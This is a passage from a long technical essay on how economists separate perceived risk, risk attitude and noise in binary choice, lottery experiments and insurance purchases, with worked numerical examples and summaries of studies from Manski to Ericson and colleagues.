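His main result replaces the bell curve with a condition on the median. At every combination of fee and risk, the noise must be as likely to push the woman towards accepting as towards refusing. She then accepts at least half the time exactly when a + bx − Dr is zero or more, with θ included in D. The observer therefore learns the sign of this sum for every offer she faces. To rule out a false set of coefficients, the observer needs some offers for which the true and false coefficients give opposite signs.

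Suppose a is zero, the true ratio is 2,000 dollars, and someone proposes 1,900 instead. For a 1 percent risk, the two ratios give different predictions only for fees between 19 and 20 dollars, which she should usually refuse if the ratio is 2,000 and usually accept if it is 1,900. Her choices on those offers can therefore distinguish the two ratios. To ensure that such offers exist for every false ratio, the theorem in Canay's lecture requires at least one feature with a non-zero coefficient to vary over the entire number line, whatever the values of the other features. It also requires that no feature be an exact linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, choices identify all the coefficients up to scale, and therefore their ratios. If the fee is the feature that varies, the first condition, taken literally, means that some offers would require her to pay enormous sums to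 work.

An analyst who assumes only that the noise has a mean of zero for every offer, rather than a median of zero, learns nothing about the coefficients, as Manski showed in 1988. A small chance of a very large shock can move the mean anywhere. So for any coefficients, the analyst can construct noise that produces the observed acceptance rates and then add such shocks until the mean is zero.

The median condition allows the spread of the noise to vary from offer to offer, which is useful when people disagree about the danger. Suppose a third of workers have a θ of 1, a third have 2 and a third have 3, but all have the same preferences. In a model with one θ for everyone, these differences become part of the noise, which spreads out as the stated risk rises. A standard logit model does not allow this change in spread. The median condition still holds if the rest of the noise is symmetric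 and unrelated to θ. The ratio then reflects the middle value of θ, 2, but it is still the product of θ and the worth of the injury.

Offers often come in a few fixed sizes. Suppose a is known to be zero and workers see only two fees for a 1 percent risk, 10 dollars, which most refuse, and 25 dollars, which most accept. The ratio then lies between 1,000 and 2,500 dollars, and more answers to the same offers will not narrow the range. According to *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023), point identification fails with discrete features even if the analyst assumes that the noise is completely independent of them. If 45 percent accepted the lower fee and 52.5 percent the higher one, a logit model would still put the ratio at exactly 2,000 dollars, but only because it assumes a particular curve between the two fees.

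Fixed sizes also cause trouble for estimation. Manski's own method, the maximum score estimator, chooses the coefficients that correctly predict the most accept-or-reject answers. Suppose the firm adds a fee of 20 dollars and workers are exactly indifferent, so the true acceptance rate is one half. This should identify the ratio as 2,000. But in a sample, the share who accept will usually be slightly above or below one half by chance. If it is above, the estimator returns the range from 1,000 to 2,000, and if it is below, the range from 2,000 to 2,500. A larger sample doesn't stop the estimator from switching between the two ranges.

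Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, prove that this happens with a broad class of estimators, and argue that we should expect such cases of indifference in real data. They propose repeating the estimate on many smaller resamples and keeping the values that appear in more than a chosen share of them, where that share is always above half. In the example, the method keeps only 2,000, because it is the only value in both ranges once their endpoints are included.

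### Measuring the noise in dollars

Arthur Lewbel's special regressor method makes more use of a feature like the fee. Suppose researchers assign fees at random, so that the fee is unrelated to the noise once the other features are taken into account. The share of workers who accept a given fee is then the share whose lowest acceptable fee is at or below it. By raising the fee in steps, the researchers can trace the whole distribution of these lowest fees without assuming its shape.

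Suppose the acceptance rate for a 1 percent risk rises in a straight line from zero at no fee to 100 percent at a fee of 40 dollars. The lowest acceptable fees are then spread evenly between 0 and 40 dollars and average 20. For a 2 percent risk, the line runs from 20 to 60 dollars, and the average is 40. Each percentage point of risk therefore adds 20 dollars, which again gives a ratio of 2,000.

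The averages depend on offering fees high enough that everyone accepts. If the fees for the 1 percent risk stopped at 30 dollars, a quarter of workers would refuse all of them. Those workers might want 31 dollars or 3,000, so the data would not determine the average, though the median would still be 20 dollars. Bontemps and Nauges, in *Endogenous Variables in Binary Choice Models*, tested the method on simulated data and confirmed that a wide enough range is crucial to its performance. They also advise caution when correcting for unequal noise or trimming extreme observations, two common adjustments.

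If these demands are met, the method can handle features that are related to the noise. Dong and Lewbel (2012), in *Simple Estimators for Binary Choice Models With Endogenous Regressors*, provide versions that allow for such features, for errors in measuring them, and for coefficients that vary from person to person. This would help a researcher who asked workers how dangerous they thought the job was. Workers who dread an injury may also rate it as more likely, which would bias an ordinary logit. Bontemps and Nauges have applied the method to a similar question, how households' perceptions affect their choice of drinking water. The researcher still needs an instrument, something that shifts the stated perception without otherwise affecting the choice.

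An older and simpler method uses the same idea with a noise distribution of known shape. In a closed-ended contingent valuation survey, an interviewer names a price for something that has no market, such as access to a fishing ground, and the respondent says only whether she would pay it. The interviewer varies the price between respondents. Cameron and James (1987), in *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys*, used this variation to estimate the coefficients and the standard deviation of the noise, and illustrated the method with a survey of recreational fishermen.

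The method works because the value of the fishing ground and the price are in the same units. Let a respondent's value be v + σε dollars, where v depends on what the researcher knows about her and σε is noise with scale σ. She says yes to a price of t if v + σε is more than t, which happens with a probability that depends on (v − t)/σ. The coefficient on the price is therefore −1/σ, so a coefficient of −0.02 means that σ is 50 dollars. Multiplying the other coefficients by 50 converts them to dollars. Because the conversion is this simple, ordinary probit software can do most of the estimation, as *Estimating willingness to pay from survey data* reported. If every respondent faced the same price, its effect could not be separated from the intercept, and σ could not be estimated.

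The injury example has the same structure. The fee coefficient of 0.02 implies a noise scale of 50 dollars, or a standard deviation of about 91 dollars given the spread of the standard logistic distribution. But this is the noise in utility divided by the utility of a dollar, so it could be large because the woman's choices are erratic or because she doesn't care much about money. Fixing the worth of a dollar at one gives a meaningful unit, but we still can't tell from her choices how much a dollar matters to her. Varying the fee also provides no information about θ.

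### Comparing groups

Coefficients can differ between two groups because of noise as well as preferences. Suppose younger workers have the coefficients from before, 0.02 per dollar and minus 40 per unit of risk, and older workers have 0.01 and minus 20. The smaller risk coefficient could mean that older workers fear injury half as much, but they may have the same fears and twice as much noise, which would halve both coefficients. The shared ratio of 2,000 dollars per unit of risk suggests the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since older workers might care half as much about both money and injury.

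Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, brought this problem to sociologists' attention. His example was the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate logit models, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8 percent for men and 4 percent for women, which suggested that universities rewarded women less for their work. But every coefficient was smaller for the women, ranging from 25 to 86 percent of the men's. Allison thought that women's careers at the time might have varied more for reasons the data did not include. Greater unmeasured variation shrinks all the coefficients together.

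Allison's solution was to assume that at least one feature has the same underlying effect in both groups. The ratio of its two estimated coefficients then equals the ratio of the noise scales, which the researcher can use to correct the other coefficients. When Allison assumed that all the features mattered equally and let only the noise differ, the estimated standard deviation of the noise was 26 percent lower for men than for women. A test did not reject this model in favour of one with different coefficients (p = 0.13). Once he allowed for unequal noise, he also found no significant difference in the effect of articles alone. The original comparison was therefore poor evidence that universities treated the women unequally, although these results don't establish that the treatment was equal.

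Allison acknowledged that if every true effect were 40 percent smaller for women, his method would attribute the whole difference to noise, and no test or larger sample could correct this. The data also provide no foolproof way to choose which coefficients to hold equal.

Choe, Jung and Oaxaca (2017), in *Identification and Decompositions in Probit and Logit Models*, studied an experiment in which men and women made an actual choice between a secure typing job and a better-paid one with random spells of unemployment. About 75 percent of the men chose the risky job, compared with 60 percent of the women. One possible explanation is that women are more averse to risk.

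Their model makes the utility of a job equal to its expected earnings, minus a penalty for the variance of those earnings, plus noise. In theory, the coefficient on expected earnings is one before scaling, so the estimated coefficient is 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the noise, as with the price in a contingent valuation survey. The estimated coefficient was 3.073 for men and 1.200 for women, which gives noise scales of 0.325 and 0.834. Risk aversion, measured as a ratio of coefficients, was almost the same, at 0.055 for men and 0.060 for women. In the estimates, noise accounts for 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage points between men's and women's rates of choosing the risky job, and risk aversion accounts for 0.2. More noise moves the rate closer to a half, and the women's rate was closer to a half than the men's.

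The result depends on small samples of 103 men and 89 women. The standard error of the women's risk aversion was 0.160, more than twice the estimate, so the two figures may be nearly equal by chance. Choe and colleagues could not quite reject the hypothesis that men and women had the same coefficients throughout (p = 0.11). Calling the difference noise also assumes that a unit of earnings is worth the same to everyone. The model would give the same estimates if men and women were equally erratic but earnings and their variance both mattered about 2.6 times as much to the men. The model also uses one probability of unemployment for everyone, though the women may have expected to be unemployed more often than the men did.

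Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that most researchers can ignore this problem, because the noise scale matters only to those who want to know about latent utility. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment changes how often people accept can compare acceptance rates. Kuha and Mills examined 100 articles that cited a well-known paper on the problem. In most of the 84 that analysed a yes-or-no outcome, the researchers were clearly interested in the outcome itself. But Kuha and Mills name economists' models of choice as a case where latent utility can be the real subject, and it is the subject for anyone trying to separate dread from perceived danger.

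In such cases, they stress that different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give very different answers. Suppose the older workers' coefficients are 0.01 and −30. The table shows what each assumption implies for older workers when the noise scale, the value of a dollar and the weight on risk (θ times D) are all set to one for younger workers.

| Assumed equal in both groups | Noise scale | Worth of a dollar | Weight on risk | Dollars per unit of risk |
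|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3,000 |
| Worth of a dollar | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| Weight on risk | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 3,000 |

Depending on the assumption, risk matters less to older workers than to younger ones, matters more to them, or matters equally to both groups. Only the last column is the same under every assumption. Older workers want 3,000 dollars per unit of risk and younger workers want 2,000, and this comparison doesn't depend on the noise in either group.

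Older workers may find the injury worse, or they may think it more likely. Suppose both groups also face the equipment charge, and the coefficients on r times m are minus 0.04 for younger workers and minus 0.03 for older ones. Dividing by the money coefficients gives a θ of 2 for the young and 3 for the old. Both groups then consider the injury as bad as losing 1,000 dollars, and the whole difference between them is in how likely they think it is. This conclusion requires that the two groups have the same loss aversion and that the injury affect the value of money equally in both. If money became less valuable after an injury only for younger workers, their θ would be above 2.

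Ratios don't help when the noise depends on the offer. Kuha and Mills show that a logit coefficient can then have the wrong sign. Suppose that before a firm hands out a safety leaflet, the index is 1 and 73 percent of workers accept. The leaflet raises average latent utility from 1 to 1.2, but it also makes workers disagree more, which raises the noise scale from 1 to 1.5. The index falls to 0.8 and acceptance to 69 percent. A logit model that assumed constant noise would give the leaflet a negative coefficient, and dividing that by the money coefficient would give a negative dollar value for something the average worker likes. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) advocates models that let the noise scale vary with observed characteristics. These models can allow for such a leaflet, but only with further assumptions about which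 features affect utility and which affect the noise.

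## Choices between lotteries with stated odds

An experimenter can try to remove perceived risk as an unknown by telling people the odds, for example by offering 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. If people believe the stated odds and act on them, only risk attitude and noise remain unknown. Risk attitude can still come from the curvature of utility, the weighting of probabilities, or both.

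### Curvature or weighting

The simplest gambles pay a single prize of x dollars with a stated probability p, and otherwise nothing. If the utility of nothing is set to zero, the gamble is worth

w(p) × u(x)

where w(p) is the weight the chooser gives to a stated probability of p. She prefers the gamble with the larger product. Raising w and u to the same positive power raises every product to that power, which leaves their order unchanged. So choices among single-prize gambles and sure sums, however many there are, cannot reveal the right power.

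Suppose Clara takes probabilities at face value and her utility is the square root of the money she wins. A 50 percent chance of 100 dollars gives her 0.5 × 10 = 5 units of utility, as much as 25 dollars for certain. Will values every dollar equally but squares the probabilities, so the same gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 dollars to him. Both value any gamble with a probability p of winning a single prize of x dollars at p²x dollars, so they always make the same choices about such gambles.

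A gamble that pays something either way can separate them, but valuing it requires a rule for weighting two prizes. Applying the squared weight to each prize separately doesn't work, because Will would then value an even chance of 100 or 36 dollars at 25 + 9 = 34 dollars, which is less than the worst he can get. Economists usually avoid this problem with a rank-dependent rule. They order the prizes from best to worst and give the best prize the weight of its probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. The weights then add up to one.

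Will gives the 100 dollars a weight of 0.25 and the 36 dollars the remaining 0.75, so he values the gamble at 52 dollars. For Clara it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 units of utility, or 64 dollars. Someone who valued the single-prize gamble at 25 dollars and this one at 57 would fall between Will and Clara. If that person's utility is a power of money, the power is about 0.75 and they give a 50 percent chance a weight of about 0.35.

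That calculation assumes a shape for utility, but the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe proposed in 1996, measures utility without assuming one. The experimenter offers an even chance of 100 or 16 dollars and asks how large the top prize would have to be to make up for cutting the lower prize to 4. Clara says 144. The experimenter then asks the same question with 144 as the top prize, and Clara says 196. Will says 136 and then, starting from 136, says 172. Each increase makes up for the same drop from 16 to 4 at the same weights, so each person's two increases must be equal in utility. The weights cancel, so the experimenter doesn't need to know them. Will's increases are both 36 dollars, so his utility is linear over this range. Clara's are 44 and 52, so each further dollar adds less to her utility.

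With simpler measures of curvature, an observer can mistake probability weighting for curved utility. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) proves that, for gambles that either raise or lower a person's wealth, her utility is strictly concave exactly when she always demands a better than fair chance of winning. The fair chance is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. But the theorem is about her subjective probability. Will would risk 10 dollars to win 10 only if the stated chance of winning were at least 71 percent, because 0.71 squared is about a half. An observer who took the stated 71 percent as his subjective threshold would wrongly conclude that his utility is concave.

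### What a price list measures

Many experimenters measure risk attitude with a list of ten choices that Holt and Laury introduced in 2002. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, gave a version of it to 72 people. Each row offered a choice between a "safe" lottery that paid $21 or $16 and a "risky" one that paid $38.50 or $1. The chance of the better prize rose from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last, and people could switch from safe to risky only once. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times. About 69 percent chose it five times or more, which researchers usually interpret as risk aversion.

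Researchers commonly get a number from the list by assuming constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Under CRRA, the utility of x dollars is x to the power 1 − r, divided by 1 − r (or the logarithm of x when r is one), and multiplying all the prizes by the same amount never changes a preference. Six safe choices then mean that r is between 0.37 and 0.64. But someone whose utilities for 1, 16, 21 and 38.50 dollars are 0, 0.60, 0.62 and 1 would also make six safe choices. She barely distinguishes 16 dollars from 21, and she would risk dropping from 21 to 16 for a fair chance at 38.50, so "risk-averse" describes her badly.

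Goeree and García-Pola therefore tested concavity without assuming a formula. They took a lottery over the same four prizes and moved probability from one middle prize to the prizes just above and below it, keeping the average payoff the same. In one case they replaced a 64 percent chance of 16 dollars with an additional 16 percent chance of 1 dollar and an additional 48 percent chance of 21 dollars. Anyone with concave utility prefers the original lottery. Each person made one such comparison for each of the two middle prizes, in six versions that differed only in their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser should answer all six versions the same way.

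Only 30 percent of the pairs of answers fitted concave utility. Two of the 72 people answered all six versions alike, and one of those two had concave utility. Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the high rates of risk aversion the list produces come more from the assumed formula than from people's preferences.

The study's evidence against the formula is stronger than its evidence against expected utility, because some of the inconsistency may be noise. If all 72 participants obeyed expected utility but chose against their preference a quarter of the time, only about two of them would give twelve consistent answers. The overall pattern of answers also differed between versions, which a constant error rate would not explain. But people may make fewer errors when the lotteries differ more, and the versions moved from 9 to 64 percent of the probability.

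### Noise as a source of false precision

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes, citing four earlier studies, that people often choose differently in apparently identical situations, even moments apart. A researcher who wants to estimate risk attitude must therefore make an assumption about this noise, and the assumption can appear to resolve questions that the choices alone do not.

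Suppose we add logistic noise to the value that Clara and Will each place on a gamble, with a noise scale of 1 for Clara and 11 for Will, whose values are in larger units. Each of them then takes a sure $36 over a 50 percent chance of $100 about 73 percent of the time. When the choice is between a sure $100 and a 50 percent chance of $225, Clara takes the sure amount about 92 percent of the time and Will about 98 percent. A researcher could use this difference to tell curvature from weighting, even though every offer here has a single prize.

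The gap depends on where the noise is added. If it is added to the logarithm of w(p) × u(x) instead, squaring both functions doubles the difference in this logarithm between any two gambles, and doubling the noise scale cancels this exactly. Clara then chooses each gamble as often as Will does. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2012) compared two common models of error under both expected utility and rank-dependent weighting, because the consequences of choosing one over the other were "at present, unclear".

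### More risk aversion, fewer safe choices

Surprisingly, when noise is added to utility, the standard models do not imply that a more risk-averse person chooses the safer option more often, even when nobody distorts the probabilities. Wilcox (2011) showed this in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015, published in a journal in 2018) showed that the problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, if utility is CRRA or CARA (constant absolute risk aversion, under which adding the same sum to every prize changes no preference) and the noise on each option is independent and has the same distribution.

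Their example is a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a 10 percent chance and 1 dollar otherwise. With CRRA utility, people with a coefficient below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and people with a higher one prefer the 5 dollars. The table gives the sure amount the gamble is worth at four higher coefficients. It also shows how often a person would take the 5 dollars when logistic noise of scale one is added either to utility or to the coefficient.

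| CRRA coefficient | Worth of the gamble | Takes the 5 dollars, noise on utility | Takes the 5 dollars, noise on the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | $3.89 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 78% | 64% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 67% | 86% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 56% | 99% |

When noise is added to utility, a person who values the gamble at 3.89 dollars takes the 5 dollars as often as someone who values it at 1.11 dollars. An observer who knows the noise scale and sees a person take the 5 dollars 67 percent of the time cannot tell which of the two risk-aversion coefficients is right, however many times the person repeats the choice.

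At high coefficients, choices drift towards an even split even though the preference for the sure 5 dollars is stronger. This happens because the utility function flattens, making every sum above a few dollars worth nearly the same. The gap in utility between the options shrinks from 1.27 at a coefficient of 0.75 to 0.70 at 2 and 0.22 at 5, while the noise stays the same size.

In this example the safe share peaks at a coefficient of about 0.75, well within the range that researchers report. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the peak falls towards 0.19, the point of indifference, as the prizes grow. Because of the peak, the model cannot give even extremely risk-averse people an estimate beyond a certain level.

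Adding more gambles can separate the two coefficients, but the results are hard to believe. If all the prizes triple, the person with a coefficient of 0.32 takes the sure sum 81 percent of the time, while the more risk-averse person, with a coefficient of 2, takes it only 56 percent of the time.

Wilcox's solution is the contextual utility model, in which the noise grows with the range of utilities on offer. In the example, the utility gap in favour of the 5 dollars is 3 percent of the utility distance between the best and worst prizes at a coefficient of 0.32 and 71 percent at a coefficient of 2, so safe choices again rise with risk aversion. Wilcox found that in one data set the model explained choices at least as well as its rivals and predicted them particularly well. However, Apesteguia and Ballester point out that it can fail when the gambles have more than three possible outcomes between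 them.

They recommend a random-parameter model, which puts the noise on the coefficient. In this model, a person's risk aversion varies from moment to moment, and she takes the 5 dollars whenever her coefficient exceeds 0.19. The higher her usual coefficient, the more often this happens, as the last column of the table shows. When they fitted both models to an earlier experiment with 253 subjects, the average CRRA coefficient was 0.66 with noise on utility and 0.75 with noise on the coefficient. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. The theory predicts that the gap widens with risk aversion, but the subjects' true coefficients are unknown, so the comparison shows how much the noise model matters but doesn't prove that the higher estimates are right.

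### Reversals that no noise model removes

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that letting a model include differences in how noisy people's choices are does not rule out reversals. By their definition, a reversal occurs when the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safer of two lotteries less often, where the riskier lottery has the same average payoff but is more spread out.

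In one example, Anne has a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, and Bob has a coefficient of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Offered 10 dollars for certain or an even chance of 4 or 16, Anne takes the sure sum 65 percent of the time and Bob 62 percent. If all three amounts triple, Anne takes it 69 percent of the time and Bob 74 percent. Tripling the amounts multiplies the difference in expected utility between the two options by 3 to the power of one minus the coefficient, which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. Their noise variances stay the same, so Bob's rate of safe choices rises more than Anne's. A researcher who saw only the larger stakes would conclude that Bob was less tolerant of risk than Anne, although his lower coefficient means he is more tolerant.

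Any two different CRRA coefficients, or any two different CARA coefficients, produce a reversal for some pair of lotteries. This is still true if the noise is distributed differently for each person, or if it varies from one pair of lotteries to another, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. If u_A is the more risk-averse person's utility function and u_B is the other person's, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio of second derivatives, u_B″(x) / u_A″(x), has no upper limit. For CRRA coefficients a > b, this ratio is (b/a)x^(a − b), which grows without limit as x rises.

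Sung and Wincelberg recommend changing the utility function instead. A researcher could choose two functions, one mildly curved and one strongly curved, and estimate how much weight each person gives to the strongly curved one. Reversals are then no longer inevitable. They disappear if the more risk-averse person's choices are sufficiently less noisy than the other person's, but they can still occur if both people's choices are equally noisy. Their paper is theoretical, but they cite an experiment by Bruner (2017) in which more risk-averse people chose the riskier of two such lotteries less often.

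The random-parameter model has no such reversals in choices between two lotteries, but Sung and Wincelberg object that it is too restrictive. If every coefficient a person might draw is risk-averse, the model implies that she never chooses the lottery with more spread when both have the same average payoff. People often do, so researchers usually add a small chance of a random mistake, which gives them one more noise parameter to estimate.

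### Choices and stated values

The earlier comparison of 64 and 52 dollars used stated values, whereas most of the models describe choices. If stated values and choices reveal different preferences, combining them would be unsafe. In experiments since the 1970s, people have chosen a safer lottery over a riskier one more often than their stated values imply. Many psychologists have concluded that people do not have stable preferences to measure.

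O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that noise can produce the same discrepancy. Suppose a woman values a gamble at 12 dollars, and her noise has a standard deviation of 4 dollars when she chooses and 2 dollars when she states a value. Offered 10 dollars instead of the gamble, she takes the money 31 percent of the time, but she states a value below 10 only 16 percent of the time, so her choices look more cautious than her valuations. Offered 14 dollars, she takes the money 69 percent of the time and states a value below 14 84 percent of the time, so her choices look less cautious, even though her preference is the same in both cases.

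A reanalysis covered 323 earlier experiments and another 424 in which the same people had both made choices and stated values. The safer option did better in choices than in stated values in 72 percent of the first set and 80 percent of the second. Stable preferences can still produce this gap between the share of people who choose the safer option and the share who value it more highly. If the noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are themselves symmetric, both shares need only fall on the same side of one half. The data rejected this weaker condition in 20 percent of the first set and 12 percent of the second. When the analysis assumed only symmetric noise, the rejection rates fell to 3 percent and zero.

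These tests use only overall shares and can easily miss real differences. In the second set, O'Donoghue and colleagues could also link each person's choice to her own stated value. They sorted the experiments into 84 groups and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. Under this stricter test, average preferences differed between choices and valuations in about 80 percent of the groups. Choices were more risk-averse in roughly half the groups, and valuations were more risk-averse in the rest. Choices tended to be more risk-averse when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and valuations when the lottery had three outcomes.

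The result could mean that preferences depend on how the experimenter asks, or that the assumption of a normal distribution is wrong. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because the median stated value was $2.77 above the mean, and the two would be equal in a symmetric distribution. In either case, a researcher who measures curvature from choices and weighting from valuations may be combining two different sets of preferences.

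### If people doubt the stated odds

All of these methods assume that people act on the odds they are told. Suppose Will does not weight probabilities, but suspects that the experimenter has fixed the coin so that the better prize has only a 25 percent chance. He then values a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars at 25 dollars, and an even chance of 100 or 36 dollars at 52 dollars, as before. The second gamble separates weighting from curvature but not from distrust, so perceived risk is again one of the unknowns.

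If Will supplies the coin, tosses it himself and picks the winning side, he has little reason to suspect a trick, so a value of 25 dollars suggests weighting. If he thinks the coin favours tails, moving the better prize from heads to tails will raise his valuation, as it did for the pessimist in the refused bet.

Someone who believes the stated odds but only partly uses them is harder to detect. Suppose she moves every stated probability halfway towards 50 percent, treating 10 percent as 30 and 90 percent as 70. A researcher would find that she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, as people often do in experiments, but mistaken beliefs would again lead to the same choices. Asking her what the chance is may not show which explanation is right, because she can repeat the 10 percent she was told and still act on 30.

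The noise problem also remains when nobody states the odds and people rely on their own beliefs. Apesteguia and Ballester note that their results extend to games in which the risk comes from another player's choice. For any given belief about the opponent, a more risk-averse player may still take the riskier action more often.

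## Insurance purchases

An insurer tells its customers what a policy costs and what it pays, but usually not how likely they are to need it. Customers have to estimate that probability themselves, so the observer again knows neither their perceived risk nor their risk attitude. Economists have tried to separate the two by comparing what people buy from different menus of policies, by checking who later made a claim, and by asking people what they expect.

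### Buyers who value a policy equally

Ericson and colleagues describe each buyer by two numbers, her perceived risk π and her risk aversion σ, and assume that she maximises expected utility. Suppose everyone faces a possible loss of 10, in thousands of dollars, and has CARA utility, so that the utility of losing x is −e^(σx). The most a risk-averse buyer will pay for full cover is the price P at which paying P for certain is exactly as bad as facing the risk uninsured:

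e^(σP) = (1 − π) + π e^(10σ)

A risk-neutral buyer (σ = 0) pays up to her expected loss, so full cover against a loss of 10 is worth 1 to her if she puts her risk at 0.10. More risk-averse buyers (σ > 0) value the same cover at 1 when they put their risk lower: at about 0.064 for a σ of 0.09, 0.035 for a σ of 0.2, and 0.004 for a σ of 0.5. Ericson and colleagues call the curve through all such pairs of σ and risk the type frontier. If full cover costs 1, everyone above the curve buys it and everyone below stays uninsured.

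Suppose 40 percent of people buy. Everyone could have a σ of 0.2, with 40 percent thinking their risk is above 0.035, or everyone could put the risk at 0.035, with 40 percent having a σ above 0.2. Both accounts fit perfectly, so an observer who sees only this choice cannot reject either the hypothesis that everyone has the same preferences or the hypothesis that everyone has the same belief about the risk. If nobody enjoys risk, the observer can infer only that everyone who refused thinks their chance of loss is at most 0.10, because anyone who thought it was higher would expect to gain from the policy.

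Offering a second group more cover at the same price, or the same cover for less, doesn't do much to separate risk from risk aversion. More people buy, but the additional buyers could have either slightly lower risk or slightly less aversion to it.

### A smaller policy at a higher rate

The observer needs a policy that appeals to one kind of buyer more than the other. A policy that covers half the loss pays 5 if the loss occurs. It is worth 0.50 to the risk-neutral buyer and about 0.71 to the risk-averse buyer, so only the risk-averse buyer takes it at a price of 0.6. The table also includes a policy that covers a quarter of the loss.

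| Policy | Price | Price per unit of cover | Worth to risk-neutral buyer (risk 0.10) | Worth to risk-averse buyer (σ 0.2, risk 0.035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter cover | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Half cover | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Full cover | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The risk-averse buyer mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, and a little cover makes that outcome less bad, so each further unit of cover is worth less to her than the one before. Every unit is worth the same to the risk-neutral buyer. Moving from half to full cover is therefore worth 0.50 to the risk-neutral buyer but only 0.29 to the risk-averse buyer.

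Ericson and colleagues turn this pattern into a single-crossing assumption. Among buyers who value a policy equally, those with higher perceived risk must be willing to pay more for a little extra cover, and this willingness must fall to zero as perceived risk does. With CARA utility, the rate at which a buyer will trade money in good times for money after the loss is

[π / (1 − π)] × e^(σ × uncovered loss)

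As cover increases, the uncovered loss shrinks and the second factor approaches one. Near full cover, risk aversion hardly matters, and what the buyer will pay depends almost entirely on her odds. This is true of any expected-utility buyer near full cover, but the assumption extends it to every level of cover, and some utility functions may not satisfy that stronger condition.

Under this assumption, their Lemma 1 gives the condition under which two policies can separate risk from preference. Suppose the insurer offers each policy on its own to a separate random sample of the same population. The two frontiers cross at exactly one point if and only if the larger policy costs more in total but no more per unit of cover. If the larger policy cost more per unit, anyone willing to buy it would also be willing to buy the smaller one, and the frontiers would not cross.

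Half cover at 0.6 and full cover at 1 meet the condition, and their frontiers cross at a σ of about 0.09 and a risk of about 0.064. Only people with a σ of 0.09 or more and a perceived risk of 0.064 or less would buy half cover but refuse full cover. If 55 percent of one group buy half cover and 40 percent of the other buy full cover, at least 15 percent of the population must be in this range. If the percentages were reversed, at least 15 percent would have less risk aversion and more perceived risk than the crossing point. The true shares could be larger, because people who would buy only half cover and people who would buy only full cover offset each other in the totals.

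The observer needs at least three policies to show that people differ from each other. The frontiers for quarter cover at 0.36 and half cover at 0.6 cross at a σ of about 0.18 and a risk of about 0.032. Suppose half cover is the least popular of the three policies, with 40 percent buying it against 50 percent for each of the others. Then at least 10 percent of people have a σ of 0.18 or more and a risk of at most 0.032, and at least another 10 percent have a σ of 0.09 or less and a risk of at least 0.064. The observer can therefore conclude that people differ in both preferences and perceived risk, without knowing how many suffered a loss.

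### Letting the price vary

With enough prices, an observer can recover the whole distribution of risk and preferences. Ericson and colleagues prove this for the textbook case in which people can buy as much cover as they like at a price of p per unit. With CARA utility and a loss of 10, a buyer chooses

cover = 10 + [log(π / (1 − π)) − log(p / (1 − p))] / σ

Suppose two women each buy 8,140 dollars of cover when it costs 5 cents per dollar. The first has a σ of 0.2 and puts her risk at 3.5 percent, and the second has a σ of 0.1 and puts hers at about 4.2 percent. If the price doubles to 10 cents, the first woman cuts her cover to about 4,400 dollars and the second to about 670. The more risk-averse woman responds less to the price, and the size of the response depends only on σ. An observer who sees a woman choose at both prices can therefore calculate σ from the change in her cover, and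 then her perceived risk from either choice.

Insurers rarely offer the same person two prices under otherwise identical conditions, and the proof doesn't require them to. It requires the distribution of cover bought by comparable groups at every price between zero and one. To see why groups can be enough, write the formula as A + Bc, where c is the log odds of the price, B is −1/σ, and A depends on both π and σ. The variance of cover across a group is then

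Var(A) + 2c Cov(A, B) + c² Var(B)

If everyone had the same risk aversion, B would be the same for everyone and this variance would not change with the price. Researchers can therefore detect differences in preferences with two prices and calculate the variance of B with three. Finding the full distribution requires data at every price, as well as the assumptions that utility is CARA and buyers make no mistakes. Ericson and colleagues leave out noise in how people value particular plans, but say researchers could add it with a known distribution.

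### The Massachusetts exchange

Ericson and colleagues applied the method to the health insurance exchange that Massachusetts created under its 2006 reform. They studied people aged 27 to 64 who bought individual policies there for the first time in January or February 2010, and focused on the most popular insurer. It sold six plans, from Bronze Low to Gold. The plans differed in their premiums, their deductibles (what a patient pays before coverage begins), the patient's share of further costs, and the most the patient could pay in a year.

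The researchers did not have random groups facing different menus, so they used the differences between plans on the same menu. In the earlier example, if the insurer offers half cover at 0.6 alongside full cover at 1, only people with a σ above 0.09 and a risk below 0.064 choose half cover. The share who choose half cover is then a lower bound on the share of such people, without subtracting one group's share from another's.

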